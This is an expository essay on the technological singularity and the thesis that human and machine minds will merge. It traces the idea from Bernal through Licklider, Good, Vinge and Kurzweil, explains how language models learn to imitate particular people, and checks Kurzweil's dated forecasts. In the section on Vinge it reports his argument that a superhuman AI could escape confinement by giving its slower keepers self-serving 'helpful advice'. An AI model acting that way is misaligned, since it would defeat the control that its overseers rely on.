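# The merger of human and machine minds, and the claim that a model can learn to think like a particular person

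## What "singularity" and "merger" mean, and how a model learns from a person's writing

The technological singularity is a predicted point after which technology, driven by greater-than-human intelligence, changes life in ways people cannot now foresee. In 1958, Stanislaw Ulam described a conversation in which the mathematician John von Neumann spoke of an approaching "singularity" in human history. The novelist Vernor Vinge and the inventor Ray Kurzweil later spread the term. Some people use it to mean a runaway growth of machine intelligence, while others use it to mean the merger thesis, the claim that human and machine minds will, or should, join into one system.

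The merger thesis long depended on equipment that nobody had, such as a scanner able to copy a brain neuron by neuron, but much of it now depends on text, which is already plentiful. The reproduction claim is that a model trained on a person's record can reproduce that person's future thinking. The record is everything the person has written, said or done that survives in recorded form.

### Three ideas under one word

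In one sense, the singularity is a point beyond which people cannot predict the future. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), illustrated this with Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. To know where Deep Blue would move, a person would have to play chess at its level. By the same reasoning, nobody can know what a mind smarter than every human would do, or describe the world after its arrival. The example also shows a weakness in the idea, because a spectator who cannot guess a single move may still be fairly sure who will win.

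In an intelligence explosion, machines design increasingly intelligent machines. The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine better than people at all intellectual work could design a better machine, which could then design a still better one. *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) treats this as the core meaning of "singularity" and distinguishes it from a speed explosion, in which machines only get faster. Suppose computing speed doubles after every two years of design work, and the designers are programs that run on each new generation of computers. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the one after that takes six months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings would take four years in total. Physical limits would stop the speed far short of infinity. Faster designers are not necessarily more intelligent, and either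 kind of explosion could in principle happen without the other.

Merger concerns what happens to people, and it does not follow from the other two ideas. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* describes one in which AI systems improve the software that trains AI systems, a second in which they also improve chips, and a third in which they also improve chip factories. None of these loops includes a human brain. Chalmers lists four possible situations for people in a world with machines smarter than they are: extinction, isolation, inferiority and integration, of which only integration is a merger.

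These ideas can be separated in other ways too. If engineers built one machine somewhat wiser than any human, but no better than they are at building its successor, people could not foresee its plans, yet there would be no intelligence explosion or merger. An intelligence explosion could also end in machines devoted to curing a known list of diseases, in which case people could foresee the results without understanding the methods. And if surgeons copied one woman's brain into a computer, where the copy ran at ordinary speed with ordinary ability, that would be a merger of a sort, but daily life might continue as usual.

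People conflate the ideas partly because each could help cause the others. Yudkowsky's example of an intelligence explosion begins with humans who use implants to think better and then design the next generation of implants. He also complained about conflating the ideas, since their bolder versions conflict. Kurzweil's school extrapolates smooth exponential curves to date future inventions, while Vinge's holds that the future past a certain point is absolutely unpredictable. Accepting a forecast for 2099 from Kurzweil's school therefore means rejecting the strong form of Vinge's view.

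### Routes to merger

The most literal route to merger is a brain-computer interface, a device that passes signals between a brain and a computer. The brain stays in the body, and the person lives as before, with an extra way to send and receive information.

Uploading, or whole brain emulation, means scanning a brain in detail and running a working copy of it on a computer. Chalmers describes a destructive version in which technicians freeze the brain, analyze it layer by layer, record the neurons and their connections, and load the result into a simulation. In a gradual version, tiny devices attach to single neurons, learn to duplicate what each one does, and replace them until no biological neurons are left. A nondestructive version would need imaging fine enough to capture individual connections from outside, and in 2010 Chalmers did not expect such technology soon.

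Chalmers considered reconstructing a person without a brain scan, using their writings, audio and video recordings, genetic material, any medical data and other people's memories of them. He thought it "not out of the question" that a superintelligence could go a long way with such material, because the general structure of human beings already limits what any one person could be like. He was aiming for something close to a functional isomorph, a system that matches the original's internal organization part for part. Training a language model on someone's letters has the more modest aim of reproducing their words.

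The loosest route to merger is a close working partnership, in which a person drafts, remembers, plans and decides with an AI system so constantly that it becomes hard to say which of them did the thinking. This requires no surgery and no copy of the person. Whether it counts as merger is partly a matter of definition, but the word would fit better if the AI could anticipate its user's next thought. The claim that a model can learn to think like a particular person is therefore relevant to this route as well as to reconstruction.

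### How a language model learns

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next word. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the text is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To produce text, a program picks one of these words at random, weighted by probability, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. If it picked "all", the model now gives "the" a probability of 0.77. Real models predict tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words, in the same way.

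The training resembles a game that Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, described around 1950. A player guesses a hidden passage piece by piece and hears the right answer after each miss. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of a model's training, the model makes similar guesses over billions of tokens. At every position, software checks how much probability the model gave to the token that came next, then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that fix its behavior, to raise that probability slightly. Nobody has to label anything, since the right answers are already in the text.

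Perplexity is the usual measure of how well a model predicts the next token. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, calculates it by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually occurred, then averaging these values. This average is the log-perplexity, and raising *e* to that power gives the perplexity. Lower perplexity is better, and a model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a perplexity of 1.

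Suppose a woman tends to close her letters with "So long and thanks for your patience". A general model and a model trained further on her old letters each assign probabilities to the last two words of a new letter. The 0.15 comes from the textbook, and the other probabilities are invented for the example.

| | General model | Model with further training on her letters |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "your" | 0.15 | 0.60 |
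| Probability of "patience" | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Log-perplexity | 2.10 | 0.60 |
| Perplexity | 8.2 | 1.8 |

A perplexity of 8.2 is about what a model would get by guessing among eight equally likely words each time. The specially trained model does far better. The comparison is fair only because the new letter was held-out data, meaning it was kept out of training and used only for the test. If the letter had been among the training texts, the model could have scored well by memorizing it.

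AI companies apply the same test on a large scale. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that modern AI mostly uses what this one process of prediction produces. OpenAI released scores for 13 of its models on held-out code alongside that argument. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that log-perplexity on that code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. So models' general ability to predict is improving fast. But code is very different from a diary, and these figures are not direct evidence about predicting a person.

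### Where the people come in

A model can predict text better if it works out who is writing. *The Author-Topic Model for Authors and Documents* (2012) demonstrated this early on, using a much simpler kind of statistical model and a collection of machine-learning papers. Knowing a paper's author significantly improved the prediction of its words. When the model instead ranked 2,037 possible authors by how well each accounted for an unseen paper, the true author came on average within the top 20. But once the system had seen enough of a paper, a rival model with no information about authors adapted better to the paper's subject.

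Large language models take this much further. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that pretraining on many writers teaches a model to simulate many characters, or personas, including forum users, novelists and fictional robots. To continue a speech by Barack Obama well, the model needs something like a model of Obama. To continue a story in which Linda asks David for a reference, unaware that he wants the same job, it needs to track what each of them believes and wants.

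The two common ways to make a language model produce one particular character are prompting and fine-tuning. Prompting gives the model text, such as a description of a person or a few hundred pages of their emails, without changing its weights. Fine-tuning changes the weights by continuing the training on a smaller, chosen body of text, as Jurafsky and Martin explain. A personal model is a language model adapted to one person by either method. Researchers call it a digital twin when they want it to answer questions as that person would.

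Both methods build on what the model has already learned. Marks and colleagues describe fine-tuning as giving the model evidence about what sort of character would write the training text, with the rest filled in from characters the model already simulates. In one experiment they cite, a model trained on examples with archaic bird names also wrote that the United States has 38 states, as if it were living in the 19th century. In another, researchers trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model wrote in German, though the training included no examples of it doing so. Facts about a person, as well as the person's own sentences, can therefore shape a personal model.

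This is the best reason to think that a modest record might teach a model a lot about a person, but it is also a reason to be suspicious when the model gets that person right. A model may get a retired naval officer's politics right because it has learned something particular to him, or because most retired naval officers in its training data held similar views. The answers would look the same until his views differed from theirs. A personal model built on a commercial chatbot also has to displace the helpful assistant character that the chatbot's makers trained into it.

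### Four grades of reproducing a person

"It thinks like her" can mean several things, and the evidence for them differs. Four grades are worth keeping apart:

1. Style: the person's vocabulary, rhythm and habits of phrase.
2. Stated opinions: what the person says they believe, in the record or when somebody asks.
3. Choices in new situations: what the person decides in circumstances that the record does not contain.
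4. New thoughts: the ideas, arguments and changes of mind that the person has later, including those that nobody asked for.

The reproduction claim belongs to the fourth grade. The grades run roughly from easy to hard, but meeting one does not always require meeting the one below it. For example, a husband may predict his wife's vote perfectly but be unable to write a paragraph that sounds like her.

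A model can learn a writer's style without learning the writer's opinions. In *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on one author each, among them Jane Austen, Herman Melville and Mark Twain. They trained each model on about 643,000 tokens and stopped at a log-perplexity of 3.0, a perplexity of about 20. Every held-out book got its best score from its own author's model, for all eight authors and in all ten repetitions. The team then replaced every content word with a blank marker, leaving only function words such as "the", "of" and "but", which reveal little about what an author believed. Models trained on the remaining text still picked up author-specific patterns for five of the eight authors.

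Even a person's style may differ between genres, so a model of someone's emails may be a poor model of their essays. *Authorship identification under domain shift* (2023) reports that one neural system won the English and Greek parts of a 2015 authorship contest but did poorly on the Dutch part. Its designer blamed a large difference in genre between the known and the disputed texts.

Perplexity can hide the fact that a model gets the writer's opinion wrong, because it averages over all the tokens in a text. Take a letter of 200 tokens in which a single token, "yes" or "no", carries the decision. If one model gives the correct word a probability of 0.5 and another gives it 0.05, their log-perplexities differ by ln(10)/200, or about 0.012, with everything else equal. Their perplexities then differ by little more than 1 percent. The second model could more than make up that difference by predicting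 the writer's commas slightly better. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* proves mathematically that, for compact models of the standard design, even a very low perplexity does not guarantee a correct prediction.

A person's opinions are not enough to predict their choices, because their writing rarely shows which commitment they would put first when two conflict. Suppose a man has written for thirty years that loyalty and honesty both matter, and a model can reproduce both views perfectly. Then his oldest friend falsifies an expense claim, and the auditors ask the man about it. What he does will depend on how he weighs loyalty against honesty, which he may never have put into words, and perhaps on how tired he is. People also act against their stated views, and a model that has learned only those views will get these cases wrong.

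A new thought is harder to predict than a choice, because there is no given set of options and the thought often depends on something that has not happened yet. In the autumn of 1838 Charles Darwin read Thomas Malthus on population and saw in it the mechanism of natural selection. A model trained on every word Darwin had written up to that August could have matched his prose, his views on species and even his decisions about which specimens to dissect. To reach the new idea, it would also have needed Malthus's book, or a correct guess that Darwin was about to read it, and then it would have had to react to the book as Darwin did. Nobody can run this test with an ordinary language model of 2026, because its pretraining almost certainly included *On the Origin of Species* and a great deal of commentary on it, and a correct answer could be mere recall.

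## The merger idea from 1929 to 2012

The merger thesis is older than the electronic computer. In 1929 the crystallographer J. D. Bernal, in *The World, the Flesh & the Devil*, described people who leave their bodies for machines and then join their brains into larger minds. Later writers added computers, a reason to expect rapid progress and, eventually, dates, which Bernal had not given. Ray Kurzweil gave dozens of dates, and enough have passed that a reader in 2026 can compare his forecasts with events.

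### Bernal's mechanical man

Bernal was a committed Marxist whose circle included H. G. Wells and Aldous Huxley, as McCray recounts in *Worldly Devils* (2015). He thought modern life had made most of the human body useless, and he estimated that a civilized worker's limbs use nine-tenths of the energy in the worker's food. His story begins with an eminent physiologist who breaks his neck and must give up either his body or his life. Surgeons keep his brain alive with fresh blood, as experimenters had already done with a dog's. Because nerves carry electrical impulses, the surgeons can connect them to instruments and motors. The brain ends up bathed in fluid inside a short, rigid cylinder. It has telescopes, microscopes and radio for senses, and jointed limbs like a crab's.

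Bernal expected this operation to become a normal stage of life. People would spend 60 to 120 years in ordinary bodies, go through a complicated and rather unpleasant transformation, learn to use their new organs, and then put off death for another 300 or even 1,000 years.

The same surgery would let people join their minds. A device that connects a nerve to a machine could also connect it to a cell in someone else's brain, by wire or by radio. Bernal thought people would use these links to cooperate at first, but that the links would become permanent and the group would start to function as one organism. Its members would stay partly distinct, because each brain would be more densely connected within itself than to the others. Older members would pass their memories and feelings to the group before they died, so the group could outlive them all. Later, artificial material would take over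 memory and reflexes, and finally the work of single brain cells. Bernal asserted without argument that replacing an organic cell with a synthetic one "would not destroy the continuity of consciousness".

Bernal asked readers to take the account as a fable. He predicted that surgeons would alter bodies before anyone knew how this would affect minds, and that it might wreck the whole person. He thought close links between minds would weaken the ego for the first time, but he could not decide whether everyone would end up in a single intelligence or in many rival ones. Even so, he gave the scheme, or something like it, "about an even chance". He guessed that perhaps a tenth of humanity, the scientists and technicians, would transform themselves and move into space. Everyone else would keep the Earth, which might become a "human zoo" so well managed that its inhabitants would never notice. A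 newspaper report, *The Man of the Future*, called the book "briskly dogmatic and provocative".

### Partners and successors

Computers became part of the merger idea after the Second World War. Later writers read more into the best-known remark from that period, about a "singularity" in history, than it supports. The remark is one sentence in an obituary, Ulam's (1958) *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, and summarizes a conversation about accelerating technology and changing ways of life. Ulam did not put the sentence in quotation marks or say who had chosen the word "singularity". The sentence does not mention intelligent machines or merger. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, noticed that von Neumann seemed to have ordinary progress in mind, but Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, presented the sentence as von Neumann's own words.

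In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) proposed a close union of people and computers that needed no surgery. He compared it to the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it, which depend on each other for reproduction and food. In 1957 he had tried to keep track of his working hours and found that about 85 percent of his "thinking" time went into getting ready to think. He spent that time finding information, converting other people's measurements to a common form and plotting graphs. Once he had plotted a graph, he could see the answer immediately. Licklider wanted computers to do the preparation while people set goals, formed hypotheses and judged the results. He thought that in many tasks the two contributions would blend so completely that nobody could separate them.

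Licklider saw the partnership as a stage between people thinking alone and machines thinking alone, which would end when people had nothing left to contribute. He was willing to concede that machines would outdo the human brain in the distant future. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking on their own before 1980, which left about five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it. He added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500". Two years after writing this, he took charge of a Pentagon office that paid for much of the early research on interactive computing.

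I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion left no role for people once the explosion had begun, but he thought engineers would need to study the brain to start one. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", which was a good guess about the systems of the 2020s. He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build the machine before 2000, which did not happen. His paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building it early.

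In his most famous sentence, Good called this machine the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Vinge quoted the condition, but Kurzweil left it out when he used the same passage to introduce part of a chapter in 2005. Good grew more pessimistic. James Barrat's 2013 book *Our Final Invention* quotes notes from 1998 in which Good suspected that "survival" in his opening line should have been "extinction".

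### Vinge's second road

Vinge presented his essay at a symposium sponsored by a NASA research center in March 1993. He listed four ways in which greater-than-human intelligence might appear:

1. Engineers build computers that are awake and superhumanly intelligent.
2. Large computer networks, together with their users, "wake up" as a single intelligence.
3. The connection between people and computers becomes so close that the users themselves count as superhuman.
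4. Biologists improve the human brain.

Only the first item leaves people out. Vinge said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He gave specific years because his friend Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had spent thirty years promising success within the next thirty.

Readers mostly remember the half of the essay about machines. In it, Vinge argued that nobody could prevent the singularity, because any country or company that held back would lose to one that did not. He also argued that people could not keep a superhuman machine locked up. He asked readers to imagine being prisoners of masters who think a million times more slowly than their prisoners do. Over several years of their own time, the prisoners could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would also set them free.

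The other half is about what he called intelligence amplification, in which people become superhuman by using computers. Vinge thought this was probably much easier than building an artificial mind, since evolution had already solved the hardest problems in producing the human brain. It was also already under way, though most of its developers hadn't noticed. He wrote that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get the maximum score on any written intelligence test. He proposed research on tools people could use away from a desk, art made jointly by people and programs, and software that would let a committee think better than its members. He thought the internet was the fastest-moving project and warned that it might bring on the singularity before anything else did.

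He also suggested letting teams of humans and computers into chess tournaments, which organizers later did. In 1998 Garry Kasparov, then world champion, played a match in which both players could consult computers. In 2005 two American amateurs with ordinary PCs won an online tournament against entrants who included grandmasters with their own computers. Chess programs kept improving, and within about a decade a human partner seldom added anything. In chess, at least, the partnership was temporary, as Licklider had expected.

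Vinge wrote that a direct link to the brain carrying 100 bits a second would already help stroke patients who could otherwise communicate only through menus. A link to the optic nerve might carry a million bits a second, but surgeons would first need to know the fine structure of the visual system and then place an enormous web of electrodes with great precision. Adding a fast new channel seemed even harder than using an existing one. Simply pushing a grid of receivers into an adult brain would not work, so he suggested experiments on animal embryos, whose brains might wire themselves to the grid as they grew.

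Vinge wrote that he had hoped to find a safer way to reach the singularity by enhancing human minds, but had not found one. One reader of his draft warned that amplified individuals would form "a rather sinister elite". Vinge added that people carry millions of years of evolved rivalry, so a mind built from scratch might be kinder than an enhanced human one. This is a serious objection to the idea, common in later decades, that people can make advanced AI safe by merging with it, because merger keeps human motives in control, including the bad ones.

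Even the best outcome troubled Vinge, because a mind that lived for thousands of years without growing would repeat itself, and one that kept growing would eventually have little in common with the person it started as. He thought that once minds could exchange information far faster than speech allows, they could copy and combine parts of themselves, and the boundaries between them would no longer be sharp. Bernal had expected joined minds to keep a certain individuality. Vinge expected the self to become far more fluid, though he believed that much of what people value, such as knowledge and memory, could survive. He still listed this second path, intelligence amplification, as a possibility in the outline of his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (2005).

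### Kurzweil's argument

Kurzweil invented reading machines for blind people, speech-recognition software and music synthesizers before he became known for forecasts, and he made merger central to those forecasts. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) he predicted that by 2099 there would be no clear distinction between humans and computers. In 2005 he brought the decisive change forward to 2045. He called this change a "merger of man and machine" in *Reinventing humanity*.

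The argument depends on exponential growth, in which a quantity repeatedly multiplies by the same factor. Kurzweil wrote in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) that people expect the future to resemble the recent past, so they miss exponential trends while they are still small. His best example is the project to sequence the human genome. In 1990, biochemists had just spent a year reading one ten-thousandth of the genome, and many thought the rest would take a century. But a lab that doubles its total every year would read the rest in 13 or 14 years, and the project finished on schedule.

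The 2005 book and Kurzweil's own summary of it contain the following chain of reasoning:

1. The computing power that a dollar buys doubles about every year. When one kind of hardware reaches its limits, another replaces it.
2. About 10 quadrillion (10¹⁶) calculations a second are enough to do everything a human brain does. Supercomputers will reach that speed around 2010, and a $1,000 machine will reach it by 2020.
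3. The resolution of brain scanners also doubles about every year, so by the mid-2020s scientists will have working models of the entire brain.
4. With the hardware and the models, engineers will build a machine of human-level intelligence by 2029. It will pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation alone.
5. Billions of nanobots, robots the size of blood cells, will enter the brain through its capillaries, exchange signals with neurons and add to a person's ability to think.
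6. The artificial part of each mind will keep doubling in power while the biological part stays the same, and in the 2030s the artificial part will become the larger one.

The last step is arithmetic. If the devices in a woman's head begin with a thousandth of her brain's power and double in power every year, they match her brain after about ten years and are about a thousand times more powerful after twenty. Her biological mind becomes a tiny share of the total without anyone deciding to replace it. But the calculation assumes that computing power inside the skull adds to a person's thinking as smoothly as extra memory adds to a computer, and nobody knows how to achieve that.

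Kurzweil's date of 2045 comes from a similar calculation. He estimated the combined capacity of all human brains at 10²⁶ calculations a second, based on ten billion people at 10¹⁶ each. If his curve holds, $1,000 will buy that much capacity by the mid-2040s. He also assumed that the world would then spend about a trillion dollars a year on computing, a billion times that $1,000, so the machines built in a single year would have a billion times the capacity of humanity. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* objects that nothing obvious happens at a multiple of a billion, and that the changes he predicts for the early 2030s would already be profound and disruptive. His argument doesn't justify so exact a year. In his 2024 book, Kurzweil keeps the 2045 date but predicts a millionfold gain in intelligence instead of a billionfold one.

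He made an even larger claim about progress in general. He thought its rate was doubling every decade, so he said the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. The number follows if the first decade runs at twice the 2000 rate, the second at four times, and so on, because 10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + ... + 1,024) = 20,460. This calculation applies the rate reached at the end of each decade to the whole decade, and smooth doubling gives about 14,800. Both totals use a doubtful unit, because there is no agreed way to count a year's worth of progress, as there is for calculations per second.

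Kurzweil denied that any of this meant the end of humanity. He wrote that future machines "will be human, even if they are not biological", because they will descend from human civilization. That makes the merger thesis partly true by definition, since a world with no biological people could still count as human.

Kurzweil expected superhuman minds to keep people who refuse to merge, out of respect for their biological heritage, and to seem like devoted servants to them. Vinge had imagined much the same, with the unaltered people enjoying "the appearance of being masters of godlike slaves", and Bernal's transformed humans regard the inhabitants of their zoo with "a curious reverence". In all three accounts the unmerged live comfortably but have no real power. Kurzweil acknowledged how this sounded in a dialogue in his book, where a woman from 2004 complains that she will be a "revered pet".

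### How the dated predictions turned out

*Ray Kurzweil's predictions* repeats Kurzweil's claim that he was right in 86 percent of 147 cases. The figure comes from his 2010 review of his 1999 forecasts for the year 2009, in which he marked 115 as entirely correct and 12 as essentially correct. In 2013 Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, recruited volunteers to judge the same forecasts, and fewer than half of their verdicts were "true" or "weakly true". Many of the forecasts say that something will be "common" or "routine", so the verdict depends heavily on how the judge interprets those words. The forecasts below are easier to check.

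| Made in | Forecast | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | $1,000 buys a trillion calculations a second | 2009 | Right. A $299 graphics card did this in 2008. |
| 1999 | People produce most text by dictating to computers | 2009 | Wrong. They typed it. |
| 2003 | Drugs let people eat as much as they like without gaining weight | 2008–2013 | Wrong. The US approved semaglutide for weight loss in 2021, and it works largely by reducing appetite. |
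| 2005 | A supercomputer reaches 10¹⁶ calculations a second | About 2010 | Nearly right. Japan's K computer did so in 2011. |
| 2005 | $1,000 buys 10¹⁶ calculations a second | 2020 | Wrong by a factor of about 200 |
| 2005 | Medicine can overcome most major diseases and dramatically slow aging | 2010s | Wrong |
| 2005 | Scientists have effective models of the whole human brain | Mid-2020s | Wrong. In 2024 they published a complete wiring diagram of a fruit fly's brain. |
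| 2005 | A computer passes the Turing test | 2029 | Already true of short conversations |

The factor of 200 in the fifth row is based on the Nvidia RTX 3080, a $699 graphics card from 2020 that performed about 30 trillion standard calculations a second, or about 43 trillion per $1,000. With the lower-precision arithmetic that AI programs can use, the factor falls to a few dozen. Kurzweil had also noted that some estimates of the computing power needed to match the brain were a hundred times lower than his. By those estimates, his prediction was roughly on time.

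The last row contains his most impressive forecast. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor $20,000 that a machine would pass a demanding version of the test, with interviews lasting hours, by 2029. Many experts thought that date was absurdly early. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, had judges chat for five minutes with a human and a language model at the same time. When the researchers told GPT-4.5 to play a particular kind of person, the judges took it for the human 73 percent of the time.

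He was therefore roughly right about computers and machine intelligence, and wrong about medicine and the brain. In his argument for the merger, intelligent machines would come from models of the brain. Engineers instead built them by training large networks on text, without working out how each region of the brain functions. The later steps toward a merger still require knowledge of the brain, because somebody has to understand a person's neurons before devices placed among them can share in that person's thinking. The nanobots that were supposed to do this do not exist either.

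### Objections and replies

In *One Half a Manifesto* (2000), Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist who helped develop virtual reality, named a set of beliefs he saw among his colleagues "cybernetic totalism". One was that people are nothing more than patterns of information. He objected on practical grounds that faster hardware does not produce better software. Large programs were fragile and bloated, and seemed to get slower as chips got faster. He also criticized the Turing test on the grounds that a computer could pass it either by becoming cleverer or because people had lowered their standards.

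Kurzweil answered that software was improving quickly too, citing speech recognition, his own industry. In 1985, $5,000 bought a program that recognized 1,000 words, needed three hours of training and worked poorly. By 2000, $50 bought one that recognized 100,000 words, needed five minutes of training and worked well. His 2005 book devotes a section to "The Criticism from Software". He proved right on this point over the next two decades, though mainly because programmers stopped writing the most capable programs by hand and trained them on data instead. This progress didn't resolve Lanier's complaint about the test, which applies even more strongly to a model that imitates a particular person, because someone like a grieving son talking to a model of his mother may imagine much of the resemblance.

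Another objection concerns Kurzweil's charts of milestones in the history of life and technology, from the first cells to the World Wide Web. He found that the gaps between milestones shrank along a straight line toward the present, but people remember recent events in more detail than distant ones. A family history would probably show the same acceleration, with one entry for the eighteenth century and ten for the past year. Kurzweil replied that fifteen independent lists of milestones gave the same pattern, which is a weak defense because all fifteen compilers lived at about the same time. In *The Singularity Myth* (2006), the physicist Theodore Modis, whose analysis of those lists Kurzweil cites in support, argued that growth in nature follows S-shaped curves, which look exponential at first and then flatten. Kurzweil accepted this for any single technology but said that a new one takes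 over each time. Computing has moved from electromechanical machines to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits, which makes a sixth technology plausible but doesn't guarantee it.

*The Singularity Isn't Near*, which Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves published in *MIT Technology Review* in October 2011, was the most careful technical criticism. Allen had co-founded Microsoft and founded an institute for brain research. He and Greaves granted that hardware might keep improving, but argued that software as capable as a human mind would need a detailed scientific theory of how people think, and that such theories do not develop at an exponential rate. Each advance in understanding the brain uncovers more specialized detail to explain, so the work gets harder as it proceeds, an effect they called the "complexity brake". They expected people at the end of the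 century to still be wondering whether the singularity was near. Vinge had similarly written in 1993 that the singularity might never come if engineers could not automate the design of ever more complex hardware.

Kurzweil replied in the same magazine a week or so later. He pointed to Watson, the IBM program that had just beaten two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and said it had acquired most of its knowledge by reading documents. He also argued that the brain cannot be as complicated as Allen feared, because its design has to fit in the genome. The genome holds about 800 million bytes, which compress to about 50 million without repetition, and perhaps half of those concern the brain. An adult brain looks much more complex because a few basic circuits repeat many times and then learn from experience.

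Both sides were partly right. Allen and Greaves were wrong that very capable AI would have to wait for a theory of human thought, but so far they have been right about the brain itself, and merger depends on the brain. Kurzweil's argument from the genome also weakens his case for merger. The 25 million bytes he estimated for the brain's design might be enough to describe how to grow a brain, but they contain nothing that a particular person has learned. He put the number of connections in a brain at about a hundred trillion. Recording a single bit for each would take 12.5 trillion bytes, half a million times his estimate for the design, and those connections would have to be copied or joined for a particular person to merge with anything.

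Some scholars of religion had a different kind of criticism. Robert Geraci, in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), compared the writings of Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec with ancient Jewish and Christian texts about the end of the world. Moravec's best-known contribution was a scene in which a robot surgeon moves a mind into a computer a few neurons at a time. Geraci found that both the ancient and modern writers feel trapped in a corrupt world of weak bodies, expect a new world to replace it soon, and believe the faithful will enter it in perfect bodies and never die. In the modern version, evolution rather than God guarantees this outcome. Geraci also thought such promises helped researchers win prestige and money.

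Much in the texts supports the comparison with religion. Vinge ends his essay with a definition of God, and the last of Kurzweil's six stages of history is called "The Universe Wakes Up". Kurzweil also keeps boxes of his late father's papers, hoping that an AI may one day use them to bring his father back in some form. He has denied that the singularity is a matter of faith, but he describes his childhood religion as "veneration for human creativity and the power of ideas", and nothing in his book suggests that he stopped believing in it.

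Forecasters who want something to be true may still be right, but their wish is a reason to check their dates. If a wish for immortality were driving the forecasts, forecasters should tend to place the event just inside their own lifetimes. Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested this in 2012 on 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive and found no such tendency. However, more than a third of the predictions fell 15 to 25 years after the forecaster made them, regardless of the decade, which suggests habit more than calculation. Kurzweil's 2005 prediction of 2029 fits that pattern, at 24 years ahead, though he had already named the same year in 1999, 30 years ahead.

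### Believers and their institutions

Enthusiasts, many of them Californian, were the first to organize around these ideas. The Foresight Institute, which Eric Drexler and Christine Peterson founded in 1986, promoted the molecular machines that Kurzweil's nanobots would require. The Extropians, who formed around the philosopher Max More at the end of the 1980s, used an email list to argue about uploading, life extension and Vinge's essay. The list's members included programmers, economists and cryptographers. In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky and two supporters founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The investor Peter Thiel became one of its main donors, and from 2006 it ran an annual conference, the Singularity Summit.

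These groups disagreed about what "singularity" meant. Yudkowsky's institute worried about an intelligence explosion in which machines would far surpass people, and it wanted to make such machines safe. Kurzweil, who spoke at the summits and served for a time as a director of the institute, expected people and machines to become more intelligent together. In 2008 he and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis founded Singularity University, which used money from Google and other companies to run courses for executives and students at a NASA site in Silicon Valley. *Time* magazine put the year 2045 on its cover in February 2011.

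Also in 2011, the Russian media entrepreneur Dmitry Itskov started the 2045 Initiative. His plan called for surgeons to move a living human brain into an artificial body between 2020 and 2025, much as Bernal had imagined, and for engineers to replace the brain about ten years later. The first deadline has passed, and nobody has attempted the operation.

Few AI researchers took part. People in the field had promised too much before. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of its founders, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Disappointment over such predictions contributed to deep funding cuts in the 1970s and again around 1990, so researchers who depended on grants had good reason to avoid anything that sounded similar. The merger thesis also gave them little to work on, since no experiment in an AI laboratory in 2005 could have tested a claim about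 nanobots in the 2030s. In 2009 a panel of leading researchers, convened by the main American association for AI, reported overall skepticism about an intelligence explosion and a "coming singularity". Gordon Moore, whose observation about shrinking transistors had inspired much of the argument, told *IEEE Spectrum* in 2008 that he was also a skeptic.

Most of them did not reject the idea that a machine could think. Vinge describes a 1992 workshop at Thinking Machines Corporation, a supercomputer maker, where participants generally agreed that a mind does not have to be made of living tissue. The majority also expected computers to match the raw power of the brain within ten to forty years. Moravec at Carnegie Mellon and Marvin Minsky at MIT, both prominent researchers, said such things in public. The others avoided attaching dates or promises of eternal life to these ideas.

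A few younger researchers were less cautious. In August 2010 Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, who were setting up the AI company DeepMind, spoke at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco. They used the visit to approach Thiel, who became one of the company's first investors.

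## Why merger is taken seriously again, 2012 to 2026

In the autumn of 2012, two years after Hassabis and Legg sought out Thiel, a neural network called AlexNet won the best-known contest in image recognition by a wide margin. Large technology companies began hiring people who could train such networks. Google hired Kurzweil that December to work on language software, and in January 2014 it bought DeepMind. The merger thesis revived along with the field. Unlike the Extropians, its new advocates ran AI companies or funded them, and several had come to the idea out of worry. They expected machines to become far more capable than people and wanted people to keep some part in what happened next.

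### From house cats to Merge Labs

At a conference in June 2016, Elon Musk said that even a kindly superhuman AI would leave people in the position of house cats, and that the best remedy he could think of was an electronic layer inside the brain. That year he founded Neuralink, which makes brain-computer interfaces. In *The Merge*, a LIFE magazine story about the company's first patient, Ashlee Vance reports that people in Silicon Valley call the moment when human and artificial intelligence become one "the Merge".

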